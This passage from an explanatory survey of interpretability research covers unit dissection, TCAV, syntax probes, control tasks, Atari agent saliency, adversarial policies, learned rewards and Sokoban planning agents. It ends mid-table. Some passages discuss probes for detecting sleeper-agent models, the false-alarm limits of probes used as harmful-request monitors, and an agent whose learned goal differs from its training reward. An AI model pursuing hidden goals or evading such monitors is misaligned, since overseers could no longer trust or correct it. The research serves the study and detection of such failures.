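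The rotated network is as accurate as the original but much less readable, at least unit by unit. This supports the premise of Filan's argument with Shah, that accuracy alone does not determine how readable a network is. An ordinary design choice can have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but left the network with significantly fewer detectors.

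### Switching units off and on

Overlap is only a correlation, so a unit may be active wherever there is a tree and still have no effect on the output. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) tested for effects by changing the units themselves in generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into a picture, and a second network is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The generator is trained to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real.

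The team used overlap to find promising units, with another network labelling the objects in the generated pictures. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, across tables of different colours, materials and shapes. They then forced sets of units off, by setting their activations to zero, or on, by setting them to a fixed value suited to the object. The average causal effect of a set of units on a concept c is

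δ = E[s(units on)] − E[s(units off)]

where s shows whether c appears at a given place in the picture. If trees cover 30% of the pixels with the units on and 5% with them off, δ is 0.25. The team also divided by how common the concept is, so that rare objects could be compared with common ones. Because objects usually depend on several units, a program searched for the set with the largest effect.

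In a generator's pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared, and windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. The team suspected that the generator had learned which objects are optional in a scene.

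Switching units on gave similar results. When the team activated the same 20 "door" units on a church's wall or over a window, a door appeared whose size and style matched the building. Activating them in the sky or on a tree produced nothing, so later layers must have cancelled the change. The team could not explain how those layers did this or how the network determined where a door belonged.

The work also helped remove ugly distortions from some generated pictures. A person needed about ten minutes to pick out 20 units that were highly active on the distortions. Switching those units off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14, and people preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time. Switching off 20 random units, as a control for any change caused simply by disturbing the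 network, left the distance at 43.17, and people preferred the resulting picture to the original 49.9% of the time.

Bau and colleagues also found a case relevant to the earlier warning about extreme examples. People who looked at the 20 pictures that most activated one unit labelled it "sofa". The program, which checked 1,000 pictures, labelled it "ceiling" because the unit was often active on ceilings in pictures outside the top 20.

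### A direction for stripes

A concept may also lie along a direction that mixes many units, where neither of these methods would look for it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a test for this called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. Its lead author is Been Kim, who wanted just enough understanding to use a tool safely, and TCAV lets a doctor or a lawyer ask about a concept without knowing any machine learning. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's idea of a zebra, an analyst follows these steps:

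1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
2. Record the activations of one layer for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector v at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations.
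5. Count the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.

S is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction v, towards "striped". Suppose a layer has two units, v is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph is (3, −1). Then S = 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so a small move towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S for each photograph, so 80 tiny increases give the same score as 80 large ones.

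A score of 0.8 means little by itself, because the classifier will produce a direction for any set of pictures, even a meaningless set. A random direction is as likely to raise the zebra score as to lower it, so the scores of many random directions should average 0.5. A single random direction can still score 0.8 or 0.2 by chance, because the gradients for different zebra photographs may well point in similar directions.

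Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random pictures, and test statistically whether the average score differs from 0.5. "Stripes" passes if it scores between 0.75 and 0.85 in nearly every run, but if the scores scatter between 0.1 and 0.9 with an average near 0.5, the analyst discards the direction. In one layer, a high score for "dotted" as a sign of a zebra failed this test.

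The team applied TCAV to InceptionV1 and the later Inception V3. Stripes mattered for classifying zebras, red for fire engines and huskies for dog sleds. The method also confirmed suspected biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the category "apron", and race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network was trained with labels for gender or race. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered for dumbbells.

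Kim's team tested TCAV on a problem where they could check separately what each network relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to see which networks could still classify the pictures. Every network had relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers this varied by network. TCAV scores closely matched these results.

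Saliency maps did much worse at conveying the same information. Fifty people looked at maps for two of these networks and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The most useful example was a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for. For grade 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that indicates a more serious grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight. TCAV didn't provide a way to do this, but it let a specialist discuss a pattern in the network's errors.

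### Syntax in language models

The classifier in TCAV's third step is a probe, and researchers who study language models often take a probe's accuracy as their result. Probing is older than deep learning. Neuroscientists used linear decoders to study what information biological neural networks represent, as Kantamneni and colleagues recount.

By 2019 the main subjects of study were ELMo and BERT, two models that had learned English from large amounts of unlabelled text. ELMo is a recurrent network, and BERT is a transformer that learned partly by filling in hidden words. Both give each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the word and those around it. No one had taught either model grammar, and researchers did not yet know whether they had learned it.

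Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for entire parse trees. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In a blog post about the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In the text, "store" is next to "was". In the tree, "store" is four links from "was", and "chef" is one link from it. This is why a reader knows that the chef, not the store, was out of food.

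The number of links between two words is a kind of distance, and so the probe looks for a matrix B that makes distances between word vectors match distances in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the two words. Training adjusts only B, using newspaper sentences that people had already parsed. For a new sentence, the program calculates the distance between every pair of words and joins the words into the tree with the smallest total length. The score is the share of true links that this tree recovers.

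| Source of the word vectors | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| None: join each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo with untrained, random recurrent weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The main evidence is the 17-point gap between the second and third rows. The untrained network has the same design and receives the same word spellings, so the gap must come from what ELMo learned. The trees also occupied few of the vectors' dimensions. The vectors in ELMo and BERT-large have 1,024 dimensions, but the score stopped improving once B kept 64 to 128.

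Hewitt and Manning chose a strict test. They acknowledged that a deep network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly parse better, but its success would reveal less about how the vectors store the tree. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), even an equally simple parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English. The vectors therefore contain more syntax than the 82.5% score reflects, because that score measures only how well syntax fits this one geometric pattern.

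In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to find where in BERT different kinds of information appear. Older language software first labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, then worked out the grammar, then who did what to whom, and finally which words referred to the same thing.

Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes for each of these tasks. The first probe received only the word vectors that enter BERT, the next also received layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. The improvement from each added layer shows where the answer becomes available. Suppose adding three layers in turn raises the score from 60 to 70, then 78, then 80. The gains are 10, 8 and 2, and their average position is (1 × 10 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 20 = 1.6. When the tasks were ranked by this average, their order matched the old pipeline.

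The order holds only on average. Probes could solve most examples in the first seven layers, probably from simple cues, and information about meaning was spread over nearly the whole network. The order could also differ in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled Toronto a city. The label changed to an organisation, meaning the sports team, only after later layers identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". A strict pipeline could not revise the result of an earlier stage in this way.

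### When the probe learns the answer

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned. If the activations still identify each word, a flexible enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "ran" is a verb, and score well even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 used for parts of speech, so "dog" might have label 17 wherever it occurs. These labels follow no pattern in English, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on the control task.

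| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe identified parts of speech about as well as the linear one, but it was far better at learning meaningless labels. Such probes were at least as popular as linear ones at the time. The usual way to keep probes simple was dropout, which switches off parts of a probe at random during training. Dropout did not help with this problem, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

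Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was slightly better than its second, and a linear probe scored 97.2% on the first and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, which helps a probe guess the part of speech. A probe on an untrained network scored 96.3%, almost the same as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

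These figures also show a weakness of the measure, which is that the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The same linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after testing a method that prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier. Other evidence suggested that this method was the least likely to learn the task by itself, yet it got 74.48% of the random labels right, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too powerful, or that the network's activations happen to suit the control task.

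### Present but not used

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern does not show how the network uses it, and that failing to find one does not prove it is absent. In a generator, the activations of any layer contain everything needed to draw the picture, so if the picture includes a door, that information must be present. This is why the GAN study turned to intervention.

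A probe can detect a concept in a layer even when the network's output doesn't depend on it. Suppose a layer has two units, a and b. Unit a responds to cows, unit b responds to grass, and the network's score for "cow" equals a. A probe can read "grass" from b with perfect accuracy, but changing b never changes the score.

TCAV does better here because it measures an effect on the output. With a concept vector of (0, 1) for grass, S = (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0, so TCAV correctly finds that grass has no effect. But if most of the analyst's pictures of grass also contain cows, the classifier may learn a tilted vector such as (0.6, 0.8), which gives S = 0.6 for every picture and a TCAV score of 1. Repeating the test with other random pictures would not expose the mistake, because the tilt comes from the concept pictures. An analyst who foresees the problem can guard against it by including pictures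 of grass without cows.

Switching b off settles the question for this network. The same reasoning applies to the dispute over attention, where researchers learned more by changing the attention weights than by reading them. But switching units off, like deleting pixels, can put a network into states that don't normally occur, and it may change nothing if another unit carries the same information.

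For a machine meant to serve human preferences, it is crucial whether the network uses its representation of those preferences to choose actions. Suppose engineers train a network to play the paperclip game. They set the human's preference θ in every round, so they have labels for training a probe, and the probe might predict θ accurately from the activations. The network could still choose its actions by copying the human's last move. To test this, the engineers would have to change the network's internal estimate of θ and see whether it makes different things. With real people, they could not even train the probe this way, because nobody can supply correct labels for everything a person wants.

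### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use much of this toolkit. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies Hewitt and Manning's probe to newer models, along with an extension that also recovers the direction and grammatical type of each link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores the same probe separately for each grammatical relation, such as subject or object, to test which relations are easiest to recover.

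Control tasks are also still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes them as a baseline for judging probes. Researchers now adapt them to new kinds of shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a state came. The control shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

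It is still an open question whether a network that contains a concept also uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to distinguish what a probe can decode from what drives a model's behaviour.

Safety researchers like probes because they do not depend on a model's self-reports. Kantamneni and colleagues list work that used probes to study whether a model represents a statement as true, and to detect "sleeper agents", which are models with hidden bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

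A probe on raw activations has also been hard to beat, as Google DeepMind found in 2025 when it compared such probes with sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues tested both on detecting harmful requests to find out whether sparse autoencoders were useful for something other than looking at features. They had reason to hope so, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts might cope better with unfamiliar cases than one that can use anything in the activations.

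The result counts against that hope more than against the features themselves. A feature can be real and still be a poor match for "harmful request", a category people created for their own purposes. Kantamneni's team found a similar result across many datasets: ordinary linear probes did better on average than probes using autoencoder features in each difficult condition they tried, including scarce data and wrong labels. In earlier work on an artificial bioweapons dataset, autoencoder features sometimes had an advantage when combined over several tokens, but Kantamneni's team found that simple methods could do about as well.

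By 2026 researchers were using probes in safety systems. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) addresses fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a new purpose but can weaken its safety training. Before the model generates any text, a linear probe on a frozen copy predicts whether a training example is harmful, with an AUC above 0.9. That prediction then adjusts how strongly training constrains the new model to behave like the old one.

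A company that replaces its models every few months would also want its probes to work on the new ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The probes stayed about as accurate, although the direction that marks harmful requests had turned by up to 35 degrees. Geometry helps explain this result. The cosine of 35 degrees is about 0.82, so a step along the new direction still moves 82% as far along the old one.

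The same study tested whether the probes respond to anything beyond alarming words. On prompts written to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly outperformed a method that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one collection of prompts also did not transfer to another, so anyone who uses such a probe as a monitor has to measure its false alarms on their own data.

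## Could anyone see what a trained agent was trying to do?

Probes need labelled examples, which are hard to supply for an agent's goal. An agent is a system that acts over many steps, such as a program that plays a game or drives a car. Human-compatible AI depends on goals at two stages, when the machine infers from people's behaviour what they want and when it acts on what it has inferred. If neural networks do both jobs, nobody can simply look up what the machine inferred or what its actions are meant to achieve.

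At each step, an agent observes a state s and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores each step, and training searches for a policy with a high expected total,

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where γ is at most 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. In an Atari game, a programmer can write R down. For a task such as driving well, engineers may instead train a network to produce the scores, using demonstrations or people's choices between two examples of behaviour. That network is a learned reward.

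### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Watching an agent cannot settle which goal it has learned. If every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged.

A less obvious case is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is 5 in a hallway and 0 elsewhere. A robot then gains 5 points when it enters the hallway and loses 5 when it leaves. Every trip that starts and ends outside the hallway earns the same total as before, so the best route doesn't change. Yet someone reading the reward function would see a 5-point bonus for entering the hallway.

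These ambiguities are harmless, because the different rewards favour the same policies. Ambiguity is dangerous when the rewards agree only in the situations seen so far. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car that learns from a human driver. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the car may learn to reward braking when the light is on. That reward fits the recorded drives but misses the reason for braking.

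In an assistance game, the robot deals with this problem by considering several possible goals. Russell describes a related CHAI method from 2017, inverse reward design, in which the robot treats the reward an engineer wrote as partial evidence of what the engineer wants. The evidence is reliable mainly in situations like those in training, so the robot is cautious elsewhere. An ordinary learned reward outputs a single number for each step, with no indication of when that number is unreliable, so someone has to check what it depends on.

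### Looking inside Atari agents

Early attempts to understand agents mostly studied policies. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) examined deep Q-networks. These networks estimate the total future reward, Q(s, a), of taking each action a in state s, and normally take the action with the highest estimate. For each of three Atari games, they recorded 120,000 game states and the last hidden layer's 512 activations in each state. They mapped the states using t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other, and coloured the map by facts such as the ball's position.

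In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Several clusters on the map showed the agent digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and the agent stayed in those clusters until it finished the tunnel. A bug in the game sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The states where this happened formed a separate cluster with high estimated values, which suggests that the network grouped states by what would happen next as well as by how they looked.

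The method also helped explain failures. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, the agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for expert players. Its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available, and it sometimes shot at divers. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, but rescuing divers earns points only after the player has collected six and surfaced. Zahavy and his co-authors reached these explanations by inspecting clusters and saliency maps, so the explanations are closer to informed interpretations than to tested results.

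Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found that gradient maps of agents were hard to read, so they blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured the effect on the policy:

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here, I is the original image, I′ is the blurred one, and π is the policy's raw scores for each action. If blurring the ball in Pong changes these scores a lot, the ball gets high saliency.

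Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The researchers watched it play and thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But while the agent lined up the shot, the map highlighted little except its own paddle and did not highlight even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked because this opponent was completely predictable. Playing the agent against a different opponent would test that conclusion more directly.

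The team also planted a fault by training some agents on screens with extra pixels that encoded an expert's next move. Control agents trained on screens where those pixels were random. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference. When 31 students watched videos of both kinds playing Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy. With saliency maps added, 58.1% picked it. However, the planted pixels sat in a separate strip at the top of the screen, where a fault is easier to spot than in the playing area.

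In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps led the researchers to a flaw in the reward. Several partly trained agents followed the corridors and ignored the ghosts they were supposed to avoid. The researchers then noticed that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero instead of a penalty.

Tools from image classification did not always work on agents. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports that ordinary feature visualisation produced images far from any valid game screen, even with the usual constraints. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, noted that nobody had systematically compared how faithful saliency maps were for agents, and did so for five methods. They also pointed out that a Q-network's output combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, so a bright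 region on a map may matter to either.

### Showing people the moments that matter

A passenger cannot watch a self-driving car in every possible situation. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the situations in which the policy treats its choice of action as important. The team, which worked at Berkeley and included Anca Dragan, called a state critical if

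maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold. For example, if steering left, straight or right is worth 10, 10 or 9, the gap is about 0.3, and the choice hardly matters. If the values are 10, −20 and −20, the gap is 20, and the state is critical.

The researchers first tested how 72 participants recruited online reacted to a policy's mistakes in Pong. People who saw the policy take the wrong action in a critical state trusted it much less than people who saw it make no mistakes. But leaving out a state that should have been critical did not significantly lower their stated trust. This is a weakness for safety, because if the policy has not learned to treat a danger as important, the only sign will be that the danger is missing from the list.

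The main study used two neural networks that steered a car in a simulator. They crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each network, its behaviour in random states, or a one-minute recording of it driving. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

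People who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups did not distinguish significantly between the policies. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy, so they increased trust in the worse one too.

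### Losing to an opponent on the ground

An agent can behave well for a long time and still fail badly in a situation nobody has tried. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) searched for such situations in games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent for hundreds of millions of steps. Gleave and colleagues held the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many steps.

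The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To check that seeing the blocker caused the falls, the team replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
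| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The team then fitted a statistical model to 128 activations in the runner's network, recorded during games against an ordinary blocker, and used it to calculate how likely the activations were in other games. The adversarial blocker produced the least likely activations. A blocker that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely, yet it won less than 1% of games. So unfamiliar activations are not enough to make the runner fall, and the analysis does not identify which computation makes it fall.

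Unusual activations might still serve as a warning, but they could also raise false alarms. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, some ordinary opponents missing from the statistical model's data produced activations as unlikely as those from random movement.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, which won at least as often as the original adversary had, this time by tripping the runner. In his review, Russell treats the work as demonstrating a view common at CHAI, that systems which seem reliable may have serious hidden faults.

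### Reading the reward instead of the policy

When an agent fails, watching it does not show whether it learned the wrong goal or pursued the right one badly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell therefore used neural network interpretability methods to examine learned rewards directly, which they believed nobody had done before. They expected rewards to be easier to understand than policies, and illustrated this with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving to the airport can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict the turns.

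The team trained networks to copy known rewards so that they could check the results. One task used an 11 × 11 grid with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent earned 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. To calculate this reward correctly, a network has to find the goal in the image from before the move and check whether the agent covers it afterwards.

Gradient saliency maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the image after the move. The researchers guessed that it had learned a shortcut. The agent hides the goal by covering it, so the network could output 1 whenever no goal was visible. The researchers tested this with scenes that would never occur in the original task.

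| Altered scene | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many extra goals | 1 | Negative |

The flawed reward still worked in a new environment with goals in both corners. It gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, so reaching a goal still earned the most reward. Agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. But if the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent trained on the flawed reward would go to that object.

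Michaud and colleagues found a similar shortcut in Seaquest, where the most salient region was the score display. The displayed score changes as soon as the agent earns a point, so the network could detect a reward without learning about submarines. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the network relied on the ball instead. Zahavy's team had earlier found that Q-networks used score pixels and had suggested removing those pixels.

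When the researchers hid the score in Seaquest, the learned reward became much noisier. An agent trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Saliency had correctly identified what the network relied on but could not show how much damage the shortcut would do.

Saliency measures changes in the reward's output, which can be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 greatly changes the output but leaves the best policy the same, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can change what the agent does. EPIC, a measure Gleave had helped develop, accounts for this, but it compares a learned reward with the true one, which engineers do not have in the cases that matter most. The team warned that its own methods could create a false sense of security.

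Another option is to learn a reward in a readable form, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can reduce performance, and instead explains ordinary learned rewards after training.

### Plans inside game-playing agents

Researchers have since found and changed plans inside agents. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents use a recurrent network and learn by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game.

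Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Drawn on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as expected if the network was still working on its plan.

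The team then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added a vector for the first step of the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the agent itself took the long route in 98.8% of levels, and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random vectors, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The paperclip game would need this kind of test.

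Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read a similar agent's plans without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represented paths. For example, a high activation on a square could mean "push the box right from here". Erasing the stored contents of these channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference was not only because there were more path channels.

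The weights showed how the plan develops. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When there are two possible routes, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

This let the researchers compare the agent's goal with the one it was trained on. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path channels did not record how long a route was. The agent usually chose short routes because they connected a box to a target sooner. By exploiting this, the team got the agent to choose the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless in Sokoban but would be hard to discover by watching ordinary games. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the agent as a real example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches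 for ways to reach an objective.

An agent may not follow a plan found in its network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, showed that the chess network Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that Leela's policy network gets wrong when it plays without its usual search program. They fed each layer's activations straight into the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if the later layers added nothing.

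In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network finally chose a different one. Look-ahead still worked in these cases, but later layers increasingly favoured safe positions over attacks, and many of the rejected moves were sacrifices. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken the preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A separate output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the correct move above the policy's choice in 97% of the puzzles. Someone who had examined only the look-ahead mechanism, or only the estimate of winning chances, would have wrongly expected the network to play the winning move.

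### The reward models behind chatbots

Developers of language models often train them on a learned reward called a reward model. It gives each reply a score, r, fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a reply that scores one point more than another should win about 73% of the time.

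In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten openly available reward models without looking at their activations. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model scored words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest.

The rankings differed markedly between models, even between some from the same developer. Only differences in score affect the predicted preferences, so comparing rankings is safer than comparing raw scores. The models also tended to overvalue common words, and their scores depended on whether the question was phrased positively or negatively.

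Most worryingly, the models gave systematically low scores to terms for groups of people, such as "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals", compared with internet users' rankings of the same subjects on a separate website. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training the models to penalise harmful replies. If insults about a group often appear in the replies that people reject, a reward model can learn to penalise any mention of the group. It would then fit much of its training data for the wrong reason, like the reward network that relied on Seaquest's score display.

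## Could the algorithm inside a network be read?

Taufeeque's team read the weights of a Sokoban agent and explained how it builds its plans. Some researchers had hoped since 2018 to explain whole networks this way, including ones powerful enough to be dangerous.

### Pseudocode for a network

In June 2018 Daniel Filan proposed a line of research he called mechanistic transparency, which CHAI announced on its website in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). Filan wanted tools that take a trained network and produce something like pseudocode, an informal description of a program that developers can read without running it. The pseudocode could use high-level steps such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each step would expand into more detailed pseudocode, down to pieces of the network that a person could work through with pen and paper within an hour.

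The pseudocode would have to be faithful, meaning that replacing every step with its expansion should produce the original network, or one so close that the differences don't matter. Filan added that, to be safe, developers should deploy the reconstructed network, since that is the one they understand.

The steps would also have to be meaningful. A useful description of an image classifier would explain how the network detects edges, uses them to find floppy ears, and combines the ears with other evidence to recognise a dog. "Apply the first 128 layers, then the last 128" is a true description of a 256-layer classifier, but it is useless because it explains none of this.

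This differs from explaining single decisions because an algorithm also covers inputs nobody has tried. One reader of Filan's proposal illustrated the difference with chess. A player asked why she moved her queen might say that she wanted to be more aggressive. For a program that uses minimax, which picks the move whose worst case is least bad, the only explanation would be that it compared 918,912 moves and countermoves. The player's answer is a better explanation of one move, but anyone who knows minimax and the program's scoring rule knows how it chooses in every position.

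Lipton's simulatability is a poor test for such programs, because a person who could step through a superhuman player's calculations in reasonable time could play as well as it does. In 2019 Matthew Barnett suggested a looser test in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, in which someone studies the algorithm for a few hours and then has to carry it out on blank paper, with no time limit. A game-search algorithm passes, but a neural network fails because nobody can memorise its weights. Commenters pointed out that a large decision tree fails too. The test therefore mostly measures whether the algorithm has a short description.

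Filan expected some parts of a network to be hard to express as pseudocode. People can't easily say how they recognise a laptop, but they can explain how they play Tetris once they have recognised the pieces. Pseudocode for a Tetris-playing network might therefore make its strategy clear but leave a step such as "locate the T-shaped piece" for feature visualisation to explain.

The programmer Wei Dai doubted that the approach would work for powerful systems. He had once rewritten software from scratch because he could not find a bug in someone else's code. He predicted that a human-level network, trained only to be capable, would turn into "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", with too many interacting modules for any team to follow. Filan replied that he hoped to find a fairly simple quantity that engineers could add to the training loss to make networks easier to understand.

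### Code as large as Linux

Chris Olah had been thinking about similar ideas, and in 2023 Filan added a note to his proposal saying that conversations with Olah had probably influenced it. In November 2019, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described Olah's position in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, warning that this was his own interpretation.

Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, compared the task to decompiling, which turns a finished program back into code that people can read. The code for a neural network might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and understandable. He thought this was possible because networks seemed to learn meaningful features, so researchers willing to inspect every neuron could work out what each one did.

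He also conjectured that readability rises and falls as models become stronger:

| Model | Readability | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
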